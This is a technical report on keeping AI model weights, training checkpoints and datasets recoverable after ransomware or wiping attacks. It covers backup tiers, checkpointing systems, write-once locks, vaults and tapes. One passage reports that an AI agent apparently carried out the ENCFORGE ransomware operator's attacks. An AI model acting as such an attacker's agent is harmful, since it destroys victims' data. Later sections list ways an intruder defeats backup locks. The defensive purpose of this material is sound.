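The machines that serve a released model hold copies of its weights, often across several cloud companies, so they act as an accidental backup. Unreleased weights and optimizer state may have no second copy. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) shows a similar split among research models. Sixteen models, the only ones cleared for release, are on the public site Hugging Face. Another 48 have public recipes but no public weights, so anyone without access to the originals has to train them again.

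An intruder may still be able to delete the serving copies in every cloud. Developers often install models on all their serving machines through a single deployment system, and whoever controls that system can remove the model everywhere. The machines may load the weights from a central store at startup and hold them only in memory or on a temporary disk. If an attacker wipes the store, each restart destroys another copy. Engineers should therefore suspend automatic restarts and shutdowns immediately after an attack, and save the weights from a running machine before repairing it.

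The rescued copy may be worse than the original for further training, because developers often compress weights to serve them more cheaply and the copy lacks the optimizer state. The copy may be safer if a cloud company keeps the weights in its own account, where the developer's administrators can't reach them. The developer should then check that its contract entitles it to get the weights back.

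Companies also delete serving copies themselves. *Model deprecations* says that Anthropic retires models to make room for new ones. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. After a model is retired, an archive may hold the only copy, even if the model wrote data that its successors depend on.

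Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a low-cost step, whereas the cost of keeping models available to customers grows roughly in proportion to their number. The promise covers most of the models that a recovery team would want back, but not half-finished models, optimizer state or a small filter model that staff used once. Anthropic made the promise for the sake of users, research, safety and possibly the models themselves, and did not say how many copies it would keep or who could delete them.

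### ENCFORGE and the price of a lost model

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described ENCFORGE, ransomware designed for AI systems. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that it encrypts about 180 file types, including checkpoints, finished weights, training datasets and the indexes that AI applications search. Sysdig calls the attacker JADEPUFFER and believes that an AI agent carries out the attacker's operations. ENCFORGE cannot send stolen data out, so the attacker's only leverage is the encrypted files.

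Clark names no company that lost a model to ENCFORGE, and there may not be one. The attacker used a server it had already broken into. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the report on the first break-in, mentions a "jail" and planted text, which suggest that the server was a decoy monitored by Sysdig, though Sysdig does not say so. The list of file types is better evidence than the attack, because it shows that somebody worked out which files an AI company would find hardest to replace.

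Clark estimates that remaking one fine-tuned model costs $75,000 to $500,000. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a company's own data. The estimate covers several training runs at current cloud prices and the engineers' time, but Clark gives no breakdown, and Sysdig, which sells security products, benefits from a frightening number. The article also says a trained model is the one thing an organization cannot simply restore, yet it recommends keeping offline or immutable copies, which would let an organization do so. A model is a set of files that staff can back up like any others. Clark argues more convincingly that the work done since the last clean copy may amount to weeks or months, as Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* also reports.

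The estimate concerns ordinary businesses, and a frontier developer would lose far more. Min and Kwak put the computing cost of a frontier-level language model at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and retraining also requires labelling, tuning and validation, which that figure excludes. A business that loses its fine-tuned model can often download the base model again and start from there, but a frontier developer made its own base model, which the attacker may also have wiped.

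In both cases, retraining depends on where the training data is stored. Clark notes that companies commonly keep it on the same machine as the model. An attack on that machine then blocks retraining until staff have reconstructed the data, and the estimate includes no figure for the cost of doing so.

Planning tools for such attacks are only beginning to appear. *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* (Poireault, 2026) describes RAID-AI, a free questionnaire in which security teams rate their own protections, including recovery, from zero to five. Nobody checks the answers, so a team could give itself the top score without ever having restored a model.

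### Eight assets in three tiers

A protected copy is worth its price if the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that loss, exceeds the cost of storage:

p × (R + T × d) > S

Here p is the yearly chance that an attacker destroys the ordinary copies, R is the cost of remaking the asset, T is the number of days remaking it adds to the whole recovery, d is the cost of a day's delay, and S is the yearly cost of storing the protected copy.

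A fine-tuned model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Storing a copy costs about $34 a year, at an assumed two cents per gigabyte a month. Even at Clark's lower figure of $75,000, and ignoring the cost of delay, the copy pays for itself if an attack is likely more than once in about 2,200 years.

Nobody knows p for an AI developer, but if one attack could wipe all the assets, p is the same for each, and the developer can rank them without it by dividing each asset's loss by its storage cost. The table does this for an imaginary developer with a trillion-weight model, a delay cost of $1 million a day and the same storage price. The sizes and delays are assumptions, which a real company would replace with its own figures.

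| Tier | Asset | Size (terabytes) | Storage per year | Loss if wiped | Loss per dollar of storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code, configurations and tokenizers | 0.1 | $24 | $60 million (60 days) | 2,500,000 |
| 1 | Human feedback and private tests | 1 | $240 | $60 million (60 days) | 250,000 |
| 1 | Best unreleased model's weights | 2 | $480 | $90 million (90 days) | 190,000 |
| 1 | Current run's latest checkpoint, with optimizer state | 14 | $3,360 | $45 million (45 days) | 13,000 |
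| 1 | Clean software images | 1 | $240 | $3 million (3 days) | 12,500 |
| 2 | Experiment records | 5 | $1,200 | $5 million (5 days) | 4,200 |
| 2 | Filtered dataset | 100 | $24,000 | $40 million (40 days) | 1,700 |
| 3 | Raw web pages | 5,000 | $1.2 million | $5 million (no delay) | 4 |

Tier 1 assets are worth protecting even if the chance of a wipe is only one in 10,000 a year. Software images are in this tier because, although staff can download most of their contents again, the whole cluster has to wait while they do. Released weights would also belong in tier 1 if they cost as little to store as unreleased ones, even if serving machines hold copies. The developer should also protect tier 2 assets, but can copy them less often if money or network capacity is short. For tier 3, it keeps the list of web addresses and the code that collected the pages, and accepts that some pages will have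 disappeared.

The raw pages are in tier 3 only because the filtered dataset is in tier 2, where the vault protects it, and training can resume from the filtered text alone. The 40-day estimate for remaking the filtered dataset assumes that the raw pages are lost too, and allows 30 days to collect them again and 10 to filter them. A developer that left the filtered dataset out of the vault to save $24,000 a year would have to protect the raw pages instead, at 50 times the price, or accept the 40-day delay.

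## Copying checkpoints and datasets out of the training cluster

A training run updates all of its model's weights every few seconds, so a checkpoint goes out of date faster than anything else on the inventory. Clusters already save checkpoints often and in several places because their hardware keeps failing. A developer can use the same system to prepare for an attack, but has to add another copy that nobody who controls the cluster can delete.

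### Sizes and transfer times

A checkpoint that can resume training is about seven times as large as the finished model. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count the bytes. The run does most of its arithmetic with a two-byte version of each weight. The optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights, also keeps a more precise four-byte version and two running averages of four bytes each. For a model with P weights (also called parameters):

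checkpoint size = (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) × P = 14 × P bytes

A trillion-parameter model therefore has a 14-terabyte checkpoint. The weights, at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes of it. The number of bytes per parameter will differ with other number formats or optimizers.

Moving a copy over a network takes

transfer time = 8 × size in bytes ÷ link speed in bits per second

| What to copy | Size | Time at 100 gigabits a second |
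|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 2 terabytes | 2.7 minutes |
| Full checkpoint | 14 terabytes | 19 minutes |
| Filtered text dataset | 100 terabytes | 2.2 hours |
| Large raw dataset, with images and video | 10 petabytes | 9.3 days |

These times assume a link that carries nothing else and runs at full speed. At 70% of full speed, the checkpoint takes 27 minutes and the raw dataset 13 days. Restoring the copies after an attack takes at least as long.

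### From the chip to the remote store

Large training clusters fail often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that a training job on 16,384 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and roughly 78% of those had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts the interval at 18 minutes for a Meta cluster of 100,000 GPUs. If the whole job then needs ten minutes to restart, it trains for only eight minutes in every 18, or 44% of the time.

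A run that fails this often can't fetch 14 terabytes from a distant store each time, so it keeps copies at several distances from the GPUs. Each GPU first copies its share of the state into its machine's main memory, and training continues while the machine handles the copy. If the training program crashes but the machine stays up, the GPU can reload from that copy.

The machine then sends a second copy to another machine, in case the first one fails. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes both copies after every training step. It sends the data when the network is idle and slows training by less than 0.9%. ByteDance's engineers sometimes remove a whole group of machines when they can't tell which one is faulty, so the system sends the second copy to a machine outside that group. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent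 up to 97% of its time on productive training.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, saved its checkpoints to shared storage about every five minutes, according to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024). Each machine could write more than 10 gigabytes a second, so a save took a few seconds.

The checkpoint in a remote store is usually the oldest copy. Meta's 100,000-GPU system writes a remote checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. The cluster trains 10 to 20 identical replicas of the model, so only one has to write its state. The system also records its position in the training data after every step, because that file is tiny. When a machine fails, its replica restarts alone and fetches the current state from a healthy replica, so Meta needs the remote copy only to restart the whole system. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this method cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised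 productive time to 80%.

Cloud companies now sell similar arrangements. Amazon's HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing keeps frequent checkpoints in memory, copies them to adjacent machines and periodically saves them to S3, Amazon's storage service. Customers can set how often to save at each level and how long to keep the copies, according to Amazon's *Announcing Managed Tiered Checkpointing for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025).

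### TierCheck and Checkmate

Frequent checkpoints take time from training but reduce the work that must be repeated after a failure. *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates that a cluster which saves every 30 minutes and breaks down every three hours loses 19% of its useful computing, even if saving takes no time. Two recent research systems try to save at every training step without slowing the run much.

TierCheck saves a full checkpoint only about every 50 steps. In between, it saves heavily compressed gradients, the corrections that each step calculates for the weights. After a failure, it loads the last full checkpoint and replays the corrections. It checks for copies first in the machine's own memory, then in the memory of another machine in the same rack, then in a remote store.

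Han and colleagues tested it on 16 GPUs in four machines, with models of up to 40 billion parameters. Saving at every step made the steps 10.7% to 15.1% longer. A 20-billion-parameter model recovered in about 9 seconds after a software crash, 18 seconds after the loss of a machine and 24 to 26 seconds after a simulated power cut to the rack. Three older systems took 33 to 64 seconds. Han and colleagues expect larger clusters to be easier, since each GPU has less to save, but they have not tried one. The compression drops about 99% of the values in the larger gradients, so the replayed model only approximates the one the cluster lost. This did no visible harm in a test on a 124-million-parameter model. A developer should still copy the full checkpoints to the vault.

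*CHECKMATE* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) creates checkpoints without involving the GPUs. Machines in a training run constantly exchange gradients, and a programmed network switch sends a duplicate of the final gradients to a few "shadow" machines with ordinary processors. The shadow machines hold their own copy of the model and use the gradients to make the same updates to it, so they always have a current checkpoint.

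On 12 GPU machines and up to four shadow machines, models of up to 13 billion parameters trained as fast as they did without checkpoints. Bhardwaj and colleagues also interrupted an image model's training at every second step and resumed it from the shadow copy, and the model's errors followed exactly the same curve as in an uninterrupted run. For a cluster of Llama 3's size, they simulated one failure per million GPU-hours and found that the method would save nearly 70,000 GPU-hours over 54 days. They call that failure rate 0.5% of Meta's, but by their own figures it is 5%. The prototype does not yet support training methods that split the optimizer state across machines, which many large runs use.

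### Why these copies do not survive an attacker

All these systems are designed for failures that leave most of the cluster, or at least the remote store, working. ByteDance has observed that machines fail independently, so it keeps four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. The worst failure Han and colleagues tested was a power cut, after which all four machines restarted and the remote copy was intact.

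Engineers usually compare checkpointing systems by the share of elapsed time that a run spends on training rather than on saving and recovering. *LayerCheck* (2026), for example, simulates failures that come between 36 seconds and three hours apart. By that measure, a copy outside the cluster that the company might need once in a decade only adds overhead, which discourages engineers from making one.

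The cluster needs a login to save checkpoints to a remote store, so an attacker who controls the cluster can use that login too, even if the store is in another city. Google Cloud's *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing* tells customers to give the cluster's checkpointing account the Storage Object User role, which includes permission to delete files, according to Google Cloud's *IAM roles for Cloud Storage*. Normal runs don't need that permission, because Google's checkpointing software never modifies or deletes its remote backups, but an intruder could use it to destroy them. AWS likewise has customers give the training job permission to write to S3.

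Once a new full checkpoint has reached the remote store, a training job using TierCheck deletes what it no longer needs at every storage level. In the 20-billion-parameter test, each cleanup shrank remote storage to 228 gibibytes, about the size of one full checkpoint. This is sensible for recovering from faults, but it leaves almost no history. If someone had tampered with the model an hour earlier, the only surviving copy would contain the damage.

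Faulty chips can cause such damage without an attacker. Salpekar and colleagues describe a case at Meta in which one faulty machine made 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, suddenly jump to enormous values. Finding the causes of such errors took from several hours to several days. In that time, a run that kept only a few recent checkpoints would have overwritten them many times.

Checkmate's shadow machines receive only gradients, so they would not copy a deletion the way an ordinary mirror does. But they are connected to the cluster's own switches, and an intruder who controlled the cluster's management system could presumably wipe them too.

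A careless attacker might erase only the storage and leave the newest training state in the memory of the GPUs and their host machines. Staff could then recover it the way they would recover weights from a serving machine, but a plan should not depend on this.

### Getting a copy into the vault

Either the vault or the cluster can start the transfer. If the vault does, one of its machines logs in to the cluster's storage with read-only access, and the cluster never holds a password for the vault. If the cluster sends the copy, its account should only be able to add files. Google's Storage Object Creator role, for example, lets an account add files but not view, overwrite or delete any.

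Fetching gives an intruder in the cluster less to work with, but it requires an account that can read every checkpoint, which would be valuable to a thief. With sending, the worst an intruder can do through the sending account is fill the vault with junk. Both arrangements need a lock against the vault's own administrators and anyone who has stolen their passwords.

The copier must not take a checkpoint that the cluster is still writing. Thousands of GPUs each save a piece, and pieces from different training steps do not form a usable checkpoint. In TierCheck, each process uploads its piece and then a small marker file, and a coordinator publishes a final marker once every process has uploaded its own. A vault copier can take only checkpoints that have a final marker like this.

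The copy should also include the small files that the checkpoint depends on, especially the training code, which changes often during a run. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts in three months across ByteDance's training jobs, mostly to modify the code or test new settings.

Old copies eventually have to be deleted, and the rule for deleting them should run inside the vault and depend on age. If the rule were to keep only the newest 24 copies, an intruder with an add-only account could upload 24 junk files and cause the vault to delete every good copy. If the rule were instead to keep each copy for 24 hours, uploading junk would not get the good copies deleted any sooner.

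### An hourly, daily and weekly schedule

When a run falls back on its newest copy, it loses on average half the interval between copies, plus the time that a copy takes to arrive. With N GPUs, an interval of I hours and a transfer time of T hours:

average lost work = N × (I ÷ 2 + T) GPU-hours

For an ordinary fault, T is close to zero. With 16,384 GPUs and a save every 30 minutes, a fault loses 16,384 × 0.25, or 4,096 GPU-hours, on average, matching Bhardwaj and colleagues' figure for Llama 3. If an attack leaves only a weekly vault copy, the average loss is about 1.4 million GPU-hours. That is more than 300 times as much, and about four-fifths of the combined loss from all 419 unexpected Llama 3 failures, assuming a save every 30 minutes.

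Google's instructions include a sample schedule that keeps 24 hourly, seven daily and five weekly copies, plus monthly and yearly ones. For a 90-day run, keeping every weekly copy until the end is simpler. The table assumes a 14-terabyte checkpoint, 16,384 GPUs and a 100-gigabit link. Its last column gives the average amount of work lost if no newer copy survives.

| Copies | Kept for | Number | Storage | Average lost work |
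|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 24 hours | 24 | 336 terabytes | 13,000 GPU-hours (49 minutes) |
| Daily | 7 days | 7 | 98 terabytes | 202,000 GPU-hours (12.3 hours) |
| Weekly | Whole run | 12 | 168 terabytes | 1.4 million GPU-hours (3.5 days) |
| Total | | 43 | 602 terabytes | |

At two cents per gigabyte a month, the full set costs about $12,000 a month. Keeping all 2,160 hourly copies would take 30 petabytes and cost 50 times as much by the end of the run. The network traffic is the same in both cases, because the cluster sends every hourly copy even if the vault deletes it a day later. Hourly copies keep the link busy about a third of the time.

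Daily copies are easy to justify. The hypothetical developer in the inventory loses $1 million for each day of delay and pays $240 a year to store a terabyte. Keeping seven daily copies costs it $23,520 a year and, compared with keeping only weekly copies, saves three days of repeated work after an attack, worth $3 million. The daily copies therefore pay for themselves if the chance of such an attack is above 0.8% a year.

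Hourly copies are harder to justify. Keeping 24 of them costs $80,640 a year and would save another 11.5 hours of work in an attack, worth about $480,000, so the expense is justified only if the chance of an attack is at least about 17% a year. Keeping only the last six lowers that threshold to about 4% and the total storage to 350 terabytes, which seems a better choice for a cluster of this size. With 100,000 GPUs, an hour of lost work costs roughly six times as much, so the six copies would be worth keeping if the yearly chance of an attack were 0.7%. These figures cover only storage, so a developer that has to rent an extra link should add its price.

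The weekly copies are kept mainly for recovering from tampering, because the daily copies go back only seven days and the median intruder in Mandiant's data went unnoticed for 14. Spies often stay longer than an entire 90-day training run. In that case even an old copy might have been tampered with, so staff would have to test the copies rather than rely on their age.

The vault can use cheaper disks than the cluster. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes a system that moves checkpoints from solid-state drives to hard disks once staff have evaluated them and found no problems. But one hard disk reads perhaps 0.2 gigabytes a second, while a 100-gigabit link carries 12.5, so the vault must spread each checkpoint over at least 60 disks to restore it in 19 minutes.

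### Datasets

Most of a dataset stays the same from week to week, so the weekly copy can include only what changed. A link that takes nine days to transfer 10 petabytes can't finish a full copy every week. A checkpoint has to be copied in full each time, because every weight changes at every training step.

The usual solution is a versioned manifest, which lists every file in one version of the dataset and records each file's size, origin and content hash. The vault stores each file under its hash. When the team changes a file, the vault stores the new version under a new hash and keeps the old one. To make an incremental copy, the copier compares the new manifest with the vault's contents and sends only the missing files. An add-only account is enough because the copier never has to overwrite anything.

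If the 10 petabytes are ten million one-gigabyte files, a manifest with 200 bytes per entry is 2 gigabytes, small enough to copy every hour. The first full copy takes nine days. If 1% of the data changes each week, each later weekly copy is 100 terabytes and takes 2.2 hours. When staff remove a bad website from the dataset, the new manifest leaves out its files, but the vault keeps them as long as it keeps an older manifest that lists them.

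Incremental copies can also serve as an alarm. If 1% of the files normally change in a week and the copier finds that 60% have changed, somebody may be encrypting the dataset, and the copier should stop and alert a person. The method's main weakness is that versions share files, so one damaged file spoils every version that includes it. The vault should therefore recalculate hashes regularly, perhaps for a few percent of the files each week, and the most valuable files should have a second, separate copy.

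For some data, the developer can store the recipe for making it instead of the data itself. A training team may have a dozen mixtures of the same text, each tokenized and in a different order. The vault needs only the text, the tokenizer, the mixing proportions and the random seed that set the order, because a program can use these to rebuild each mixture exactly. A recipe is a good substitute if its inputs are also in the vault, it gives the same result every time, and running it doesn't delay the recovery. Filtering is often too slow. The imaginary developer needs ten days to filter its raw data again, but only 2.2 hours to copy back the 100-terabyte result.

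A run can also restart before its dataset is fully restored. If it reads 100 terabytes over 90 days, it needs about 1.1 terabytes a day, which the link delivers in a minute and a half. Staff can restore the checkpoint and code first, then the data for the next day of training, and the rest while the cluster trains. This works only if the team wrote the data to disk in the order the run reads it, so that one day's reading does not touch every file, and if the vault has a record of how far the run had got. Meta's engineers require that their runs never skip a batch or train on it twice, so the small position file they save at every step would have to go into the vault with each checkpoint.

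## Making backups that a stolen administrator account cannot erase

### Beget, November 2026

Beget, one of Russia's largest hosting companies, rents out virtual servers, runs customers' websites and registers domain names. Antoniuk reports that on the night before Monday 2 November 2026, attackers got into the systems that manage Beget's infrastructure and ran scripts designed to erase data. The scripts wiped virtual servers, cloud storage and Kubernetes services, which run customers' programs across many machines. According to the Коммерсантъ newspaper report *Провайдер Beget признал потерю облачной инфраструктуры при кибератаке* (2026), the attackers also knocked out email, the domain name servers, the customer control panel and Beget's own website. The attack is unattributed. No group had claimed it by 4 November, and Beget would not disclose how the attackers got in.

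Beget had two kinds of backup for its virtual servers. A binary backup copies the whole virtual disk, so staff can restart the server directly from the copy. A file-level backup contains only the files, so somebody has to set up a new server to put them on. The attackers destroyed every binary backup. On 4 November the file-level backups seemed intact, but two days later Beget said they would be available to only about half of the virtual-server customers. Открытые системы's *Beget сообщил об уничтожении своей облачной инфраструктуры* (2026) reports that staff had checked all the surviving backup servers, which implies that some had not survived.

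Beget was slow to return even good backups to their owners because staff first had to work out whose they were. The company had lost some of its latest records of which account used which services and had to reconstruct them. Maersk had a similar problem when NotPetya destroyed the index of its backups. An AI developer should store in the vault a record of which training run and step each checkpoint came from.

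Beget's staff had to inspect more than 1,000 servers by hand. By 5 November they had restored 60% of the shared web-hosting servers and 40% of the dedicated servers that Beget manages for customers, according to *Beget восстанавливает сервисы после сбоя* (Черников, 2026). Dedicated servers that customers manage themselves were already back by 4 November, perhaps because Beget's management systems could not log in to them. On 15 November, BFM.ru's *Beget сообщил о новой кибератаке* (2026) reported a denial-of-service attack that Beget believed was meant to disrupt the recovery. The services Beget had already restored kept running.

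Whoever attacked Beget effectively had its administrators' powers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Essential Eight maturity model* warns that intruders with a privileged account may destroy all the data it can reach, including backups. A company can protect its backups by making them impossible to delete for a time, slowing their deletion, or storing them where the account can't reach them.

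### Locks with an expiry date

Write-once storage records a date for each file and blocks overwriting or deletion until then. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that S3, Amazon's storage service, keeps every version of a file and applies each lock to a single version. If an intruder saves an encrypted file under the same name, the locked original remains as an earlier version.

When S3 receives an ordinary delete request for a locked file, it reports success and adds a marker that hides the file, but the locked version remains. S3 returns an error only if the request is to delete the locked version. Staff who find a store that looks empty after an attack should therefore check for hidden versions before concluding that the data is gone.

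S3 has two strengths of lock. In governance mode, an account with a special permission can remove the lock. Amazon's web console includes the override in its requests by default, so an intruder with that permission could delete a locked file without noticing the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the file or shorten the lock period, not even the root user, who otherwise controls the whole account. DoiT, a cloud consultancy, says Amazon's support staff can't either. S3 also offers a legal hold, which has no end date, but any account with the right permission can remove it.

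Only compliance mode protects a backup from a stolen administrator account. The strictest level of Australia's Essential Eight model likewise requires that even backup administrators be unable to change or delete backups during the retention period, as reproduced in The Art of Service's *ACSC Essential Eight BACKUP-ML3*. Governance mode is still useful for a trial, because nobody can correct a mistake in compliance mode until the lock expires.

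The settings for new copies also need protection. A lock that the copier sets on one file overrides the store's default, so an intruder who controls the copier could give each new copy a very short lock. A policy on the store can prevent this by setting a minimum lock period.

### Ways round a lock

An attacker can get around a compliance lock by closing the account that contains the files, which AWS describes as the only way to delete them early. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a vault in Amazon's backup service that offers some protection against this. The vault always uses compliance mode and keeps the copies in an account that belongs to Amazon. If an attacker closes the customer's account, the customer can still restore the copies until a post-closure period ends, so somebody has to notice the closure before then.

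An attacker who cannot erase the backups may still prevent recovery by locking the owner out of them. AWS warns that an intruder with root access to a backup account can make the backups inaccessible even though they are still safely in the vault. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises customers to agree with their provider in advance on another way to get access, such as a passphrase that the customer keeps on paper and gives to the provider over the phone.

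A lock also depends on the clock that determines when it expires. In a public cloud, the provider runs that clock. A company that buys its own write-once storage may let its administrators set the time, or let the storage system copy the time from a server they control. If an intruder then moves the date forward a year, every 30-day lock expires at once. Some storage products have a second clock that administrators cannot reset, and a buyer should ask for one.

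An intruder can get past the locks without changing the clock, by stopping new backups and waiting for the locks on existing copies to expire. If each copy is locked for 30 days and the last one arrives on 1 March, no copy is locked after 31 March. NCSC therefore wants an alert whenever backups stop, when someone requests a mass deletion, and when someone tries to change retention periods, encryption or administrator accounts. The alert should go out even if the attempt fails, and by a route that still works when the company's own systems are down.

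Amazon's event hold does more to prevent locks from running out unnoticed when backups stop. While the hold is on, the expiry date moves forward each day, so it is always, say, 30 days away. The countdown starts only when somebody releases the hold. If staff release a copy only after testing a newer one, the last good copy stays locked even if the backups stop. An intruder who releases every hold still has to wait 30 days before deleting anything. Storage costs grow if staff forget to release old copies.

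#### Keys

Most companies encrypt their backups, so an attacker who destroys the only key makes the backup unreadable even if the files are intact. A lock that prevents the files from being deleted doesn't protect the key. If an administrator can destroy the key at a week's notice, a 90-day lock on the files gives only a week of protection.

By default, Amazon's vault uses a key that Amazon owns, which the customer's administrators cannot delete. AWS recommends this default, and recommends that customers who want their own key keep it in a different account. A developer that doesn't want its cloud provider to hold the key to its unreleased weights has to store the key elsewhere and protect it. NCSC suggests printing the master key as text or a QR code and putting it in a safe. A typical 256-bit key is only 64 characters long.

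A paper copy of one master key is enough to recover thousands of backups if each backup has its own key, the master key encrypts those keys, and the vault stores the encrypted keys beside the data. Many cloud key services never release keys they generate, so the developer must generate the master key elsewhere. It can keep a second paper copy in another building or split the key among several people. Staff should also test restoring a backup using only the paper copy, because one mistyped character makes the key useless.

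#### Bad copies

If an intruder encrypts or alters a checkpoint before the copier collects it, the vault will preserve the damaged version. Testing the copies helps, and so does keeping earlier versions, provided that the vault deletes them according to their age rather than how many there are.

Staff can detect later encryption of a copy by comparing its hash with the one the training program recorded when it saved the checkpoint, but this will not reveal changes made to the model before the save. To look for those, they can load the checkpoint, train for a few steps and compare the model's errors with the original log, though this may miss subtle changes made by a capable intruder. For a 14-terabyte checkpoint, the test requires at least 100 chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each, so a developer might run it weekly rather than daily.

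### Delays and approvals

Delayed deletion gives the company time to cancel a deletion request. In soft delete, one version of this, the storage system hides the data and keeps it for a set period in an area where customer accounts cannot delete anything. The period starts when somebody requests the deletion, whereas a lock normally starts when the copier saves the file. A copy that is 29 days into a 30-day lock has one day of protection left, but a 30-day deletion delay would protect it for 30 days after the request. NCSC points out that the delay achieves nothing if nobody notices the request before the delay ends.

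A company can also require several people to approve before a backup can be deleted. In NCSC's version, no customer account can delete backups, and any exceptional deletion goes through a channel the customer and provider have agreed on beforehand. An attacker would then have to break into a second, separate system.

Suppose a company has five approvers, and an attacker has a 5% chance of deceiving each one or stealing their login, independently of the others.

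| Approvals needed | Chance that the attacker gets enough | Chance that enough approvers are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99% |
| 5 of 5 | Under 0.0001% | 59% |

The last column assumes that each approver has a 90% chance of being reachable in an emergency. Requiring three of five approvers is a sensible choice, especially if the same people must also approve a restoration. But the figures in the middle column don't apply if all five log in through the company's ordinary identity system, because an intruder who controls that system can reset their passwords and approve the request alone.

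Nobody can delete backups from a vault in compliance mode, so the scheme in AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* controls only restoration. The customer sets up a second cloud organization for recovery, with its own logins, and appoints a team of approvers there. After an attack, a recovery account asks for access to the vault, and the approvers receive an email and vote on a website. If enough of them agree, the recovery account gets a view of the vault from which it can restore backups but not change or delete them. An administrator of the vault can't remove the team without the team's approval.

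Amazon doesn't charge extra for this scheme, but it has two weak points. Amazon hosts all approval teams in its Northern Virginia region, so a failure there could delay a restoration elsewhere. Approvers may also never see an emailed approval request if it goes to a company mail system that the attacker has wiped.

### A vault account that fetches its own copies

Production administrators cannot delete backups kept in a vault that is in a separate cloud account, has its own logins and fetches its own copies, even if the files have no lock. The vault must also be separated from the account that manages the company's cloud organization, because that account usually has power over the accounts beneath it. AWS warns that someone with root access to either the management account or the backup account can make a vault's backups inaccessible. An engineer who administers both production and the vault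 from one laptop also undoes the separation.

*Offline backups in an online world* (2019), by James L, a researcher at NCSC, describes how to make cloud storage behave more like an unplugged disk. It advises companies to let only a few machines write to the backup, to give them valid credentials only during a transfer, to let them add files but not change any, and to refuse all connections the rest of the time. Ransomware can then reach the backup only from one of those machines during a transfer, and even then it can't overwrite older copies. A daily 14-terabyte checkpoint takes 19 minutes on a 100-gigabit link, so the connection would be open for 1.3% of the day. With hourly checkpoints, it would be open for about a third of the day, and the benefit would be much smaller.

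Storage that refuses connections is less secure against a human intruder than an unplugged drive, because anyone who steals an account that can reopen the connection can do so remotely. James L considers the two equally safe from ransomware, which is reasonable for malware that attacks whatever it can reach.

### Unplugged disks and tapes

No administrator account can erase a tape on a shelf. James L's rule is that at least one backup should be offline at any moment, so a company needs at least two sets of tapes or disks and should never connect them all at the same time. A company could follow the 3-2-1 rule (three copies, on two devices, with one offsite) and still leave all three copies within reach of one account. Tapes in a robotic library are not offline until somebody takes them out, because the library's control software can load any tape and overwrite it.

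Unplugged copies can still be burned, stolen or lost. To restore from tape, staff also need a working drive and a list of what is on each tape. Copies in a data centre are exposed to physical attack too, which a software lock can't prevent. Antoniuk reports that the drone strikes on Yandex hit three data centres and forced two of them offline.

The comparison below assumes the storage price given earlier of two cents per gigabyte a month, a tape drive that reads 0.4 gigabytes a second, and 18-terabyte cartridges at $100 each.

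| | Immutable copy, online | Offline copy on tape |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restore a 14-terabyte checkpoint | 19 minutes | About 10 hours with one drive, plus fetching the tape |
| Cost of one such copy for a year | $3,360 | $100, plus drives and staff time |
| Age of the newest copy | An hour to a day | Typically up to a week |
| Resistance to a stolen administrator account | Good, if the intruder cannot reach the account, clock or key | Complete while the tape is out of the drive |
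| Resistance to a flaw in the storage software | Poor, since one flaw may affect every copy | Good |

The ten hours matter less than the age of the copy, because a wiped cluster is likely to need days of other work before it can use a checkpoint. A week of lost training costs the hypothetical developer in the inventory $7 million, so tape alone is a poor choice for a current run.

That developer should probably have both locked online copies and tapes. It would normally recover from the online copies, and use the tapes if an attacker had bypassed the locks. Its tier 1 assets, including one full checkpoint, come to about 18 terabytes, so a weekly set fits on two cartridges. Adding the 100-terabyte filtered dataset takes another six cartridges, and four drives could read that dataset back in about 17 hours.

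### How long to lock a checkpoint

The lock has to outlast the time that an intruder spends inside the company. Suppose the intruder arrives D days before the attack, the vault takes a copy every I days, and staff need E days after the attack to find a clean copy and restore it. The newest copy from before the intruder's arrival may be D + I days old when the attack comes, and its lock has to hold for another E days. The retention period R must therefore be:

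R ≥ D + I + E

If D is 14 days, the median Mandiant reports, copies are made daily, and an investigation takes 15 days, then R is 14 + 1 + 15, or 30 days. But half of intruders stay longer than the median. For spies, the median is 122 days, which makes R 138 days.

The table prices four schedules at $3,360 a year per checkpoint, for a training run long enough to fill each one.

| Schedule | Longest intrusion covered | Copies | Terabytes | Cost per year |
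|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily for 30 days | 14 days | 30 | 420 | $100,800 |
| Daily for 138 days | 122 days | 138 | 1,932 | $463,680 |
| Daily for 30 days, weekly for 144 | 122 days | 47 | 658 | $157,920 |
| Daily for 30 days, monthly for a year | About 320 days | 42 | 588 | $141,120 |

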